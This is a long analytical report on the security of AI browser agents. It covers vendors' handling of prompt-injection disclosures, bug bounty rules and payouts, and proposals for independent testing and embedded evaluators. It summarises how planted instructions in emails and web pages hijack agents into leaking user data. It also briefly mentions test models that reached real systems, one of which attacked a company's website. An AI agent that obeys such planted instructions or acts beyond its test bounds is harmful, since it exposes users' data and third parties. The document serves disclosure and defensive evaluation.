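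Responses from the same vendor also varied widely from one report to the next. Anthropic confirmed ShadowPrompt within a day but didn't answer the Washington researchers. Perplexity responded to Brave in two days but took 43 days to acknowledge the file theft. Bugcrowd, the platform that handled that report, may have caused part of the delay. It raised the report to the top severity level on the thirtieth day.

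Perplexity took ActiveFence's report seriously only after ActiveFence went public, and it switched off the command interface that SquareX had found only after SquareX did the same. The sample is small, but in both cases publication seems to have achieved what the private report had not.

### Rejected, merged and silent outcomes

Anthropic first rejected Johann Rehberger's 2025 report on the upload gap in Claude's sandbox as out of scope. To its credit, Anthropic reversed that decision, but a less experienced researcher might have accepted it, and the public would then not have known about the gap.

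Vendors also close reports as duplicates, as Anthropic did with Zenity Labs' second report on Claude's sandbox. This is often reasonable, but it means the vendor has known about the flaw for longer than the published dates suggest, since the earlier report may never become public.

Merging reports can also make an unfixed problem look fixed. Anthropic merged Manifold Security's report on simulated clicks into the ClaudeBleed report, then marked that report as resolved although the weakness remained.

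Vendors fix some flaws without announcing it, as Rehberger found with Operator. They have reasons to stay quiet: an announcement may help attackers target people who haven't updated, and users don't need to do anything when the change is on the vendor's servers. But without an announcement, it's hard to tell a repair from a temporary measure or from attacks that failed by chance. Customers who don't know that a protection exists also won't notice if it disappears, as the DNS fix in Claude's sandbox did.

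In January 2026, Trail of Bits left the products it had tested unnamed after their vendors declined coordinated disclosure. It didn't report why they declined. Withholding the names kept the products' users from becoming obvious targets, but it also spared the vendors public criticism and left customers unable to find out whether their own browser was among those tested. Coordinated disclosure normally lets a researcher publish after the deadline even if the vendor refuses to cooperate, because otherwise vendors could easily avoid embarrassment by refusing.

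Even competitors can coordinate disclosure. In October 2025 Brave found a prompt injection flaw in Opera's Neon browser. At Opera's request, Brave published its other findings first and released the details of this flaw later.

Researchers may also see little point in reporting a weakness that every vendor already knows about. *MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes Mozilla staff, now lists 44 automatically discovered attacks, up from 37 in an earlier version. The team ran them against three language models on simulated websites, so no single company's finished product was at fault. The general weakness, that models sometimes follow planted instructions, had been public since 2023, so OpenAI and Anthropic would have learned nothing new from a report of it.

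Both companies train their models on attacks that have succeeded, so 44 new examples might still improve the next version. Syros and colleagues made the system's code public, so any vendor can generate such examples for its own agent. Attackers can do the same, although they would have to adapt the code to real websites.

### What finders gain, and what makes a finding credible

Most of the outside researchers who find these flaws have something to sell. LayerX, for example, sells protection for AI browsers. On 21 May 2026, about a month before BioShocking became public, LayerX announced that Amazon's cloud customers could buy its product directly through Amazon's security service. LayerX also says on its website that Akamai, a large internet infrastructure company, is acquiring it. Eyal Arazi, LayerX's head of product marketing, explained the attack in Techstrong TV's *Inside BioShocking*,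 and the programme's advice to businesses included buying third-party controls for AI browsers. Such controls may help, but LayerX's account of BioShocking doesn't include a test of whether they would have stopped the attack.

Minor findings can also attract publicity. Aurascape (2025), another security company, issued a press release 22 days after it reported a flaw in ChatGPT's agent mode. Aurascape itself said the flaw was confined to temporary virtual machines and didn't affect customers' data.

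Brave gains from showing that rival browsers are unsafe, and its researchers gain professional recognition. *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, a page on the personal website of Brave's Shivan Kaul Sahib, lists coverage of the team's work by TechCrunch, NBC News and others. Sahib also writes that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in Atlas. If so, Brave's research made a competitor's product safer, but this is Sahib's account, not OpenAI's.

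Academics have fewer products to promote, but they need publications, and a browser with security flaws makes a better paper than a secure one. Vendors, by contrast, want a flaw to look small, rare or already fixed, and they can withhold the evidence.

An invented name makes a flaw without a CVE easier to find and discuss, but it doesn't show how serious the flaw is or how many flaws the name covers. ShadowPrompt refers to one chain of errors in one extension. Zenity used the name PleaseFix in March 2026 for attacks on Comet's access to files and passwords. In August, Calcalist's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* used the same name for attacks on five products, including some attacks that could take over accounts or whole devices. A vendor that says it has fixed "PleaseFix" would therefore have to specify which of these attacks it means.

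Details also get lost as a finding spreads. According to the headline of Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet*, a single email hijacked all five browsers, but the article described emails, calendar invitations and social media links as separate ways in. A monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, classified the BioShocking demonstration as an incident with "direct and realized" harm in an entry marked as AI-generated, *BioShocking Exploit Exposes Major Security Flaws in AI Browsers* (2026). The only credentials taken were ones that LayerX had planted for its test. Anyone who counts such entries to estimate how often criminals attack browser agents will get too high a number.

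A testing firm's commercial interests seldom lead it to fake a demonstration, because the vendor can check the result and has reason to expose a fake. They have more influence on which products the firm tests, how severe it calls the result and what remedy it recommends. Readers can therefore take the demonstrated result fairly seriously while giving less weight to the firm's severity claims and recommendations.

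Anthropic and Arkose Labs supported Koi's ShadowPrompt finding, which makes it more credible because neither had a reason to help Koi. Koi also praised Anthropic's security team as responsive, although describing a negligent vendor would have better promoted the product Koi advertises at the end of the same post. The Washington researchers published their test pages and prompts so that others could repeat the work. Wang and colleagues, a separate academic team, then found data crossing between sites in two of the same browsers.

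BioShocking has less support. No vendor has publicly confirmed LayerX's account of it, and no named outsider has reproduced the attack. But LayerX described a specific result on six named products, and any of their makers could have disputed it. LayerX's earlier ClaudeBleed finding also held up, since another researcher had reported the same flaw and Anthropic changed the extension. These are reasons to believe BioShocking worked when LayerX tried it, but they don't show whether Anthropic has since replaced the patch that failed.

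## What bug bounties reward and leave out

Security firms publish findings partly to attract customers. A bug bounty gives other researchers a reason to test the same products, because the vendor pays them for reporting flaws within its stated scope. The bounty's rules influence which flaws people look for and what the public learns about them.

### From report to payment

A bug bounty's scope lists the products and kinds of flaw the company will pay for. When a researcher reports a flaw, the company or a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd tries to reproduce it, checks whether anyone has reported it before and rates its severity. The payment depends mostly on that rating.

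Anthropic's bounty policy of 7 May 2026 requires a working demonstration and pays only the first person to report a flaw. Testers may attack only their own accounts, must go no further than they need to prove the flaw, and may not keep any data they collect. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days. It says it supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them to coordinate the timing and to tell nobody about a flaw until it gives written confirmation.

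Testing someone else's product can break its terms of use or the law, so many programmes include a "safe harbour", a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Anthropic's promise applies if the company decides, "in our sole determination", that the researcher acted in good faith. It also binds only Anthropic, and tests of a browser agent often involve a mailbox or code repository run by another company that has made no such promise.

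*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws. Of the policies that mentioned AI, 67% offered some form of safe harbour, compared with 18% of those that did not.

### Security flaws, model behaviour and invited contests

An ordinary security bounty covers a company's code and infrastructure. Anthropic's excludes "issues related to model content and responses", such as jailbreaks, and directs those reports to a separate email address.

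Bug bounties for model behaviour pay people to make a model break its own rules. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced rewards of up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's restrictions across a range of questions. OpenAI offered the same sum for one that made ChatGPT agent answer a set of dangerous biology and chemistry questions.

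Prompt injection against a browser agent doesn't fit neatly as either a model-behavior problem or a security flaw, because the model misbehaves but the result is ordinary data theft. Most companies that address it treat it as a security matter. Piao and colleagues found prompt injection in scope in 10 of the 14 cases where a policy mentioned it, but jailbreaking in only 3 of 11. Google excluded jailbreaks partly because a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. That reason doesn't apply to prompt injection, where the attacker harms someone else.

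Companies also run contests for invited researchers over a few days or weeks. Microsoft's bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for work accounts, ran from 17 February to 18 March 2026 and was open only to participants in its Zero Day Quest hacking event. Microsoft invited up to 45 researchers to that event. One way to qualify was to have earned an award for a critical flaw in cloud or AI products during the previous year.

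### The rules at five companies

All five companies' programmes have accepted reports about AI products, but the terms for agents are recent. Google started a separate reward programme for AI products in October 2025. Its examples of qualifying flaws include an injection that sends a summary of someone's email to an attacker, according to OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*. SecurityWeek reported that the top standard rewards were $20,000 for altering a victim's account or data and $15,000 for stealing sensitive data. In December 2025, Parker announced rewards of up to $20,000 for breaching the security boundaries around Chrome's agent.

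Microsoft added Copilot Mode in Edge to its *Copilot Bounty Program* on 27 October 2025, three months after launching the feature and four days after announcing Copilot Actions. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for harms that don't qualify as conventional security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). Researchers had previously needed an invitation, according to heise online's *OpenAI supplements bug bounty program with data security*. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reported that the program covered Atlas and offered up to $7,500.

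The Perplexity entry is based on how the company handled individual reports, so it shows what Perplexity has accepted but not its written terms. A dash means that the announcement, policy or cases behind an entry leave the point unclear.

| Programme and date | Is injection against an agent in scope? | Harm to be shown | Required success rate | Top payment | May the finder publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
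| OpenAI safety bounty, March 2026 | Yes | A harmful action or a leak of the user's sensitive information | At least 50% | $7,500 | — |
| Anthropic security bounty, May 2026 | Not named; problems with model responses are excluded | A flaw in code or infrastructure | None, but the report must be reproducible | — | Yes, after written confirmation and with agreed timing |
| Google AI products, October 2025 | Yes | A changed account, stolen data or similar harm | — | $30,000 advertised; $20,000 standard | — |
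| Google Chrome's agent, December 2025 | If it breaches a security boundary | A breach of that boundary | — | $20,000 | — |
| Microsoft Copilot, including Edge, April 2026 | Yes | A security impact on someone other than the attacker | None, but the flaw must reproduce on the latest version | $30,000 | Under Microsoft's coordinated disclosure rules |
| Perplexity, cases from September 2025 to March 2026 | It has accepted some reports | Theft of local files reached the top severity level | — | — | Zenity Labs published after the fix |

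Anthropic's policy is least clear about prompt injection. A researcher could report a hijacked agent as a security flaw and Anthropic could treat it as a problem with the model's response. The company's reversal over the upload gap in Claude's sandbox shows that its staff can disagree about how to classify a report.

Some of these amounts may have changed. In 2026 Google lowered certain Chrome and Android rewards but expected its total payments to rise, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. In November OpenAI raised its maximum payout for exceptional critical findings, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. The company also planned a security sprint with outside researchers, Ticong (2026) reported in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*.

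### One report under two sets of rules

Suppose a researcher finds an injection that makes a browser agent reveal the subject line of one email. It succeeds in three tries out of ten.

The report would probably earn nothing under OpenAI's safety bounty, because the attack's 30% success rate is below the required 50%. But ten tries is a small sample. An attack that works half the time would still succeed three times or fewer in about 17% of such samples, so the researcher would have good reason to keep testing. OpenAI would also have to decide whether the subject line was sensitive, which it would be if it contained a login code but might not be if it read "Lunch on Friday?"

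Microsoft's Copilot bounty sets no minimum success rate, so the same result against Copilot in Edge could qualify if engineers were able to reproduce it. As of November 2024, Microsoft's severity guide for AI systems rated an injection that takes another user's data as "Critical" if it requires no action from the victim and "Important" if the victim must click at least once. The guide does not distinguish between stealing one subject line and stealing a whole mailbox.

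If Microsoft rated the report Important and classed it as manipulation of the model's response, the researcher would receive $1,250 to $4,000, depending on its quality. Classing it as information disclosure would raise the maximum to $6,000. But Microsoft also considers how easy an attack is to carry out, so a 30% success rate could lower the rating. Microsoft may also refuse to pay for a category of flaw if it is already investigating a broad fix, and prompt injection could easily be such a category.

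OpenAI's threshold has a practical purpose, since attacks that rarely work are slow to confirm. Piao and colleagues found that other vendors also cite poor reproducibility as a reason for excluding AI flaws. However, a criminal doesn't need a 50% success rate, because an attack can be repeated. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of working, an attacker who plants the instruction in two emails succeeds at least once 51% of the time. The threshold therefore excludes some attacks that would work well in practice, and OpenAI may never hear of them if researchers see no point in reporting them.

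### Published payouts

Companies publish totals for their bounties but rarely say how much of the money went to flaws in agents. Google comes closest because it reports AI figures separately. In the first year of its AI bounties, Google (2025) received more than 150 reports and paid over $55,000, or roughly $370 per report. One report in six led to a key improvement. An event where invited participants tested language model products produced 35 reports and paid more than $87,000, about $2,500 per report.

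The next invitational AI event, in Tokyo in April 2025, drew over 70 reports and paid more than $400,000 in rewards, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. The higher payments suggest that a small group of specialists can find a lot in a short time, but they don't prove that a contest is a better way to find flaws, because invited researchers usually have a record of serious findings.

Google paid more than $890,000 through its AI programme in 2025, SecurityWeek reported. That is about 5% of the $17 million it paid to over 700 researchers across all its programmes that year.

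OpenAI's figures are smaller. Quinn, in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*, found that the safety bounty had rewarded two reports within days of its launch, at an average of $500. OpenAI's older security bounty had by then rewarded 417 reports, with an average payment of $590.95 over the previous three months. The security bounty's advertised maximum was $100,000 at the time, so the maximum is a poor guide to what a typical finder receives.

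Microsoft paid over $20 million for 2,531 eligible reports between July 2025 and June 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges*. The average of about $7,900 per report covers all of Microsoft's products, so it can't be used to judge Copilot. Anthropic's policy gives no totals.

### Do bounties show that an agent is safe?

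The best argument for bounties is that they get skilled people to test the product customers use. Bounty hunters test the real browser with its current protections, which many academic studies do not do, and they have the vendor's permission. Three vendors paid bounties for Weizman's BragJack attack, which a test of the model alone would have missed.

Money and broader scope seem to attract more researchers. Microsoft paid 562 people in the year to June 2026, up from 344 the year before. ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program* attributed part of the increase in payments to a new policy called "In Scope By Default", which rewards some research that traditional programmes would have excluded. AI tools that help people find bugs also contributed to the increase.

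But if a wider scope brings in more findings, a narrow one leaves some flaws unreported. Reward sizes have a similar effect. SecurityWeek reported in 2026 that Google still offered up to $250,000 for a full chain of flaws that compromises Chrome, over twelve times its top reward for breaching the boundaries around its agent. The full chain is probably much harder to build, but the larger reward still gives specialists a reason to work on it instead of the agent. OpenAI's biology prize for ChatGPT agent was more than three times the most it offered in March 2026 for hijacking an agent and stealing a user's data.

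The rules can also discourage researchers from testing whether a fix stops variants of the original attack. Anthropic pays one bounty for multiple flaws with the same underlying cause. This makes sense for ordinary software, where one repair should remove them all. Variants of a prompt injection also share a cause, but stopping one may leave the others working. A researcher who shows that a fix for nine variants misses a tenth may therefore earn nothing.

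Companies are screening bounty reports more strictly because they receive so many poor ones. In October 2026, Google temporarily stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its open-source bounty after a surge in automated submissions, many of them invalid (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). The pause did not cover Google's AI programme. Anthropic's policy lets it close theoretical reports written by AI, and its requirement for a working demonstration helps filter them out. Stricter screening may also exclude reports of real injections that work only occasionally.

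Confidentiality is a bigger problem for customers than for vendors. A vendor can fix a flaw without disclosing it publicly, but a customer who sees no published findings can't tell whether researchers found nothing or agreed to wait. Anthropic's policy requires researchers to get written confirmation before they publish, but sets no deadline for providing it. Piao and colleagues counted ten companies with private programmes, whose scope only invited researchers could see. Some secrecy protects users until a fix is ready, so confidentiality is hardest to justify when the waiting period has no clear end.

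Even a bounty with a broad scope and prompt publication would produce a list of flaws rather than an attack success rate. Researchers report the attacks that worked and usually leave out the hundreds that failed. Gray Swan's public contests recorded both, which made it possible to calculate a success rate.

The number of accepted bounty reports is not a reliable measure of an agent's security. Suppose 500 researchers find 20 flaws in one browser, while ten researchers find five in another. The second browser has fewer reported flaws, but its testers found more than twelve times as many per person. Bounty totals seldom include how many people looked, how long they spent or how skilled they were. A vendor with few accepted reports may have a secure agent, or few people may have had a reason to test it.

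## The case for independent verification

A list of reported flaws doesn't tell customers how often an agent fails. For that, they mostly depend on figures that the vendor produces about its own product. The argument for having someone else check those figures has four premises:

1. A vendor's attack success rate depends on attacks, product versions and grading that the vendor chose.
2. Outsiders have found serious failures that such rates don't cover.
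3. Buyers can't test agents well themselves.
4. An outside body with proper access could.

If all four are true, someone the vendor does not control should check its security claims. The evidence for the first two is already strong. The claim about outside bodies is less certain, because few have had that kind of access to a browser agent.

### Choices behind a vendor's figure

The success rate of attacks on Opus 4.5 rose from 1.4% to 16.7% when Anthropic retested it with stronger attacks. The US government's AI Safety Institute found a bigger increase in January 2025, when it tested an earlier Claude model on the public benchmark AgentDojo. Its technical post *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reported that the strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%.

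Vendors also decide which figures to stop publishing. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic dropped its measure of direct prompt injection when it released Opus 4.6, arguing that indirect injection matters more to businesses. The reason is sound, but the change makes it harder to compare newer models with older ones. Anthropic also disclosed that, under time pressure, it had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested the model. The company judged the risk of doing so insignificant because the model had shown no sign of dangerous goals.

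Outside testers make choices too, and some of their figures are wrong. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, audited a benchmark for agents that read email, files and databases. The benchmark's software never delivered 39 of its 43 planted instructions, but it counted every run as an attack. It also counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, even if the agent was using it for the user's task. For example, if an attacker wanted an agent to copy bank details from a database, an agent that ignored the attacker and used the same database to look up a supplier for the user would have counted as hijacked.

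Shaw, an independent researcher, scored 258 recorded runs twice, first by the benchmark's method and then by checking what the agent had actually done with the tool. The attack success rate was 21.7% (56 runs) by the benchmark's method and 1.2% (three runs) by the direct check. One open model's reported rate of 62.8% fell to zero in corrected tests. Shaw audited only one benchmark and was also presenting replacement software, but the errors are specific enough for others to check.

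Shaw had to compare the benchmark's code with its data to find these errors, because its reports contained only percentages. A vendor's private test could contain similar errors that nobody outside the company could find. Some would make the product look safer than it is, since an agent can't obey an instruction it never receives. Anthropic avoids that error by counting only attacks that reach the model. Outsiders' numbers are therefore not automatically better than vendors', but any number is more reliable once someone without a stake in it has examined how the tester produced it.

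### Failures that the figures miss

Published attack success rates don't cover flaws in the software around the model, such as ShadowPrompt or the gaps in Claude's sandbox. A vendor can fairly answer that no single figure covers everything and that its own staff, who can read the source code and the agent's full reasoning, find far more flaws than outsiders.

Even when insiders find more flaws in total, they can overlook some that a newcomer would notice. In 2026, a staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing agents. The tester found several new vulnerabilities, although Anthropic's engineers had built those systems and worked with them for much longer. This is one case and does not concern the browser product, but it suggests that outside testing is useful even at a company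 that tests itself heavily.

### What buyers can do for themselves

VentureBeat advises companies to ask vendors for attack success rates for each kind of product, to commission independent attacks before they deploy an agent, and to spend 30 days comparing the vendor's claims with independent results before they expand its use. This advice is feasible for a large bank but not for a dentist's office or a person booking a holiday.

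Even a capable buyer would need many attempts to test a vendor's security claim. If the true attack success rate is 0.3%, a tester needs about 1,000 independent attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Comparing two weak products takes fewer, but Shaw calculated that reliably detecting a drop from 60% to 35% would require 62 attack scenarios for each product. Old attacks copied from the web seldom work, so the buyer would also need better ones.

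Buyers might not need to test if they could force vendors to disclose more. VentureBeat reported that purchasing departments had begun to ask for figures on agent security. So far this pressure has produced little public information. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which covers 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025, gives these counts:

| What the researchers looked for | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
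| No published results from internal safety tests | 25 |
| No public information about third-party testing | 23 |
| Documented third-party testing | 3 (Claude, ChatGPT and Codex) |
| A safety document specific to the agent, not just its model | 4 |
| A bug bounty or a programme for reporting flaws | 18 |

The most autonomous products weren't much better documented. Of the 13 agents that could do the most without supervision, only four had any published safety evaluation of the agent itself, according to the AI Agent Index website.

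These counts measure what customers can see, which may be less than what vendors have done. Trail of Bits audited Comet in April 2025, but the researchers found no third-party testing for it because the firm's account appeared after the cutoff date. The researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

Customers learn little from being told only that a security test took place. HubSpot, which sells business software, disclosed that its agents had undergone a penetration test, in which hired experts try to break in, but it published neither the method nor the results.

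### Who could do the checking

Five kinds of outside testing already exist. The table describes typical arrangements, and individual contracts differ.

| Form | Access | Independence | Right to publish | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned audit, such as Trail of Bits on Comet | Can include the design and unreleased versions | The vendor pays and agrees the scope | Depends on the contract; the Comet account appeared ten months after the tests | Low unless the auditor releases its tests |
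| Contest run with vendors or governments, such as Gray Swan's | Usually models with tools, not finished products | The organiser often has vendors as customers | Usually totals, with the attacks held back | Good for stored attacks, poor for human creativity |
| University study | The product any customer can buy | Mostly free of vendors, with some corporate gifts | Full | Good if the team releases its test pages, until the product changes |
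| Government testing | Early versions, if the vendor agrees | No sales to make, but dependent on vendors' cooperation | Agencies and vendors often release only summaries | Low for outsiders |
| Embedded assessors | Internal models, records and sometimes staff | The vendor controls access and may approve the staff | Their own reports, with redactions | Low, because the evidence stays inside the company |

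No form of independent verification is strong on every criterion. University researchers can publish freely but often can't tell whether a refusal came from code or from the model's training. Embedded assessors can check this, but readers may never see their findings.

The best example of what an outside body can achieve comes from a US government agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the AI Safety Institute. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT agent in July 2025. That September, OpenAI reported in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* that CAISI had found two previously unknown software flaws in the product. When CAISI exploited these flaws and also hijacked the agent, it could take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on sites where they were logged in. The attack worked about half the time, and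 OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

Testers would have missed the software flaws if they had tested only the model, and the hijacking if they had done only an ordinary code review. OpenAI chose to publicise this case, which reflected well on the company, so the case doesn't show how often government testing finds problems or what happens when a vendor disagrees. But it supports the premise that an outside body with access can find serious failures in this kind of product.

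Governments have not turned this into regular public testing of browser agents. In answers to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI listed the US and UK institutes among the testers of its models, along with METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. Much of this work examines what a model could do if people misused it or if it acted against its developers. The outside assessments of GPT-5 covered long-running autonomy, deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking, according to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*. VentureBeat reported that in January 2026 CAISI asked the public for information on securing AI agents and warned that they might be open to hijacking.

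### Embedded assessors and what they have agreed to assess

In late 2026, two vendors let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". The team has six members. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to redact some sensitive material, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

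METR's first results, reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concern how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, so readers at least know that they must take part of the reasoning on trust.

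The arrangement still allowed METR to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed an early warning threshold that Anthropic had set for itself.

OpenAI followed on 16 November, on tighter terms, with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by Transluce, describes a six-week visit starting in early December. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

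Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms of the arrangement. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Critics pointed out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September to provide employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the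 relationships over time.

The agreed scope of the assessments limits their use for browser agents more than the terms of access do. OpenAI said the first assessments would focus on "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use". Apollo is examining whether models covertly work against their developers, and METR is looking for misbehaviour in a large training run. Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception, while Goodfire is studying the inner workings of models. None of the announced work tests whether a planted email can make ChatGPT send a customer's data to a stranger.

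The assessors' reasons for working inside the company also apply less well to browser agents. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model comes too late, because some of the worst risks arise earlier, during a company's internal use. Most known failures of browser agents were in the finished product, where an extension trusted the wrong sender or a sandbox allowed outbound traffic it should have blocked. An assessor who studied only training runs would miss these failures.

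Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or falsify a developer's stated safety claims. This approach would suit security claims about browser agents, such as Anthropic's claim that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. An assessor could read the records of the runs, check the grading, confirm which safeguards were on, and then bring in its own attackers.

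### Speed, secrecy, money and false comfort

Products change faster than auditors can work. The Claude extension went through eight releases between the version Manifold Security tested in May 2026 and the one The Hacker News examined in July. A six-week audit of the earlier version would have described software that many customers no longer used.

Repeating part of the audit on every release would help. Software can rerun stored attacks and check fixed boundaries, such as whether the sandbox blocks outbound DNS lookups, with little effort. Such a check would have caught the DNS gap when it reappeared in Claude's sandbox. Human attackers would still need to test the product regularly, because it can keep blocking the stored attacks while becoming more vulnerable to new ones.

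Publishing tests creates a different problem, since criminals can copy the attacks and vendors can train on them until a good score means little. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix the problems found before publication. That protects customers in the short term but does not stop vendors from training on the test.

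Testers could instead publish the method, the number of attempts and the results, while keeping the attacks themselves private and replacing them regularly. The public then couldn't repeat the test. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, argued that repeatable tests matter alongside access. A second tester could repeat the test after receiving the attacks in confidence. This compromise would still be better than a private test that only the vendor has run.

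Financial independence is harder to achieve. An auditor paid by a vendor may want to be hired again, and most security firms that work without the vendor's money have products to sell. Anthropic writes that its evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. OpenAI's arrangement with Goodfire is further from that ideal. The main readers of Goodfire's work are OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work.

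Transluce refuses payment, which removes one source of pressure, but OpenAI still decides what Transluce may see and whether to invite it back. Vendors could pay into a common fund that assigned testers to products, so that no vendor chose its own tester. Even then, readers would need to know about any remaining ties. A finding would be more convincing if two testers with opposite interests, such as a vendor's auditor and a rival browser maker, agreed on it than if only one of them reported it.

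Outside testing can also do damage. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported on four incidents in which Anthropic's models reached real systems during tests. In one, a model attacked a real company's website. All four happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner, and the models were running without the cyber safeguards of released products. Browser-agent testers can reduce this risk by using the shipped product, dummy accounts and imitation websites, as Wang and colleagues did in their study of leaks between sites.

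The objection about false reassurance should most affect how testers report their results. A customer who sees a badge reading "independently tested" may assume that the agent is safe and give it access to a bank account they would otherwise have kept from it. The certificate could then leave them worse off than having none. A simple pass mark is therefore a bad idea for a product that fails with some probability. A dated report with a failure rate, a list of what the testers left out and an expiry date is less likely to mislead, though fewer people will read it.

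These objections narrow the case for independent verification but don't defeat it. Outside checks are worth having if they are repeated, specific and open about who paid for them, but a single audit that ends in a badge might not be worth having.

### Legal duties and channels for reporting flaws

The laws in force in December 2026 require little of this. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closest. As adopted in 2024, it requires software makers, from 11 September 2026, to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. Nearly all the findings about browser agents were researchers' demonstrations, so this duty would not have applied to them. The act's main security requirements take effect in December 2027. It classes browsers as "important" products, which makers may assess themselves only if they follow recognised standards.

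Other laws deal with the model instead of the browser. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing, but that testing is meant to address large-scale risks. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks. A vendor could meet both requirements without letting anyone test its browser agent.

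Voluntary commitments go a little further. Anthropic says it has signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Transluce will describe its working conditions at OpenAI using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, so readers can see what limits it worked under. Neither the accord nor AEF-1 sets a test that a browser agent must pass.

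Longpre and colleagues (2025) made three proposals about reporting in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*:

- Researchers should report flaws in a standard format and follow agreed rules of conduct.
- Developers should run reporting programmes with a broad scope and a safe harbour for researchers who act in good faith.
- A shared system should pass each report to every company it may affect.

The last proposal suits browser agents especially well, because one attack often works on several of them. LayerX told Anthropic about BioShocking 98 days after it told Perplexity. A shared reporting system could have notified all six vendors on the same day. Better reporting would complement independent measurement but could not replace it.

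### What a checkable claim would state

Vendors could make their claims easier to check without waiting for a law or a new institution. At a minimum, a claim about an agent's resistance to attack would include eight details:

| Detail | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Product version | A fix or a flaw may exist in one release and not in the next |
| Settings | An agent that acts without asking is a different product from one that waits for approval |
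| Attacks | Old attacks copied from the web fail far more often than ones adapted to the target |
| Attempts allowed | Against one model, a rate of 4.7% for a single attempt became 63% after a hundred |
| Definition of success | A stray word in a summary and a stolen mailbox should not count as the same result |
| Safeguards on | Companies that use the model through an API may not get the browser's protections |
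| Tester | Readers can then look for a commercial interest |
| Date | Attackers learn, so the same rate means less a year later |

The tester should also keep a record of each run. Shaw's replacement software saves every action the agent took, which defence blocked it and whether the agent met the attacker's goal. Anyone who doubts the definition of success can then rescore the same runs.

For example, a vendor might name an outside firm that it paid to test version 2.1 of its browser agent in the first week of December, with default settings and every safeguard that customers get. Human attackers, who could adapt their methods, made ten attempts in each of 200 scenarios. An attempt succeeded only if private data reached an outside server. Six of the 2,000 attempts succeeded, in five different scenarios. The vendor could advertise a 0.3% attack success rate, but a customer could also see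 that attackers got through in 2.5% of the scenarios. Another tester could repeat the test on version 2.2.
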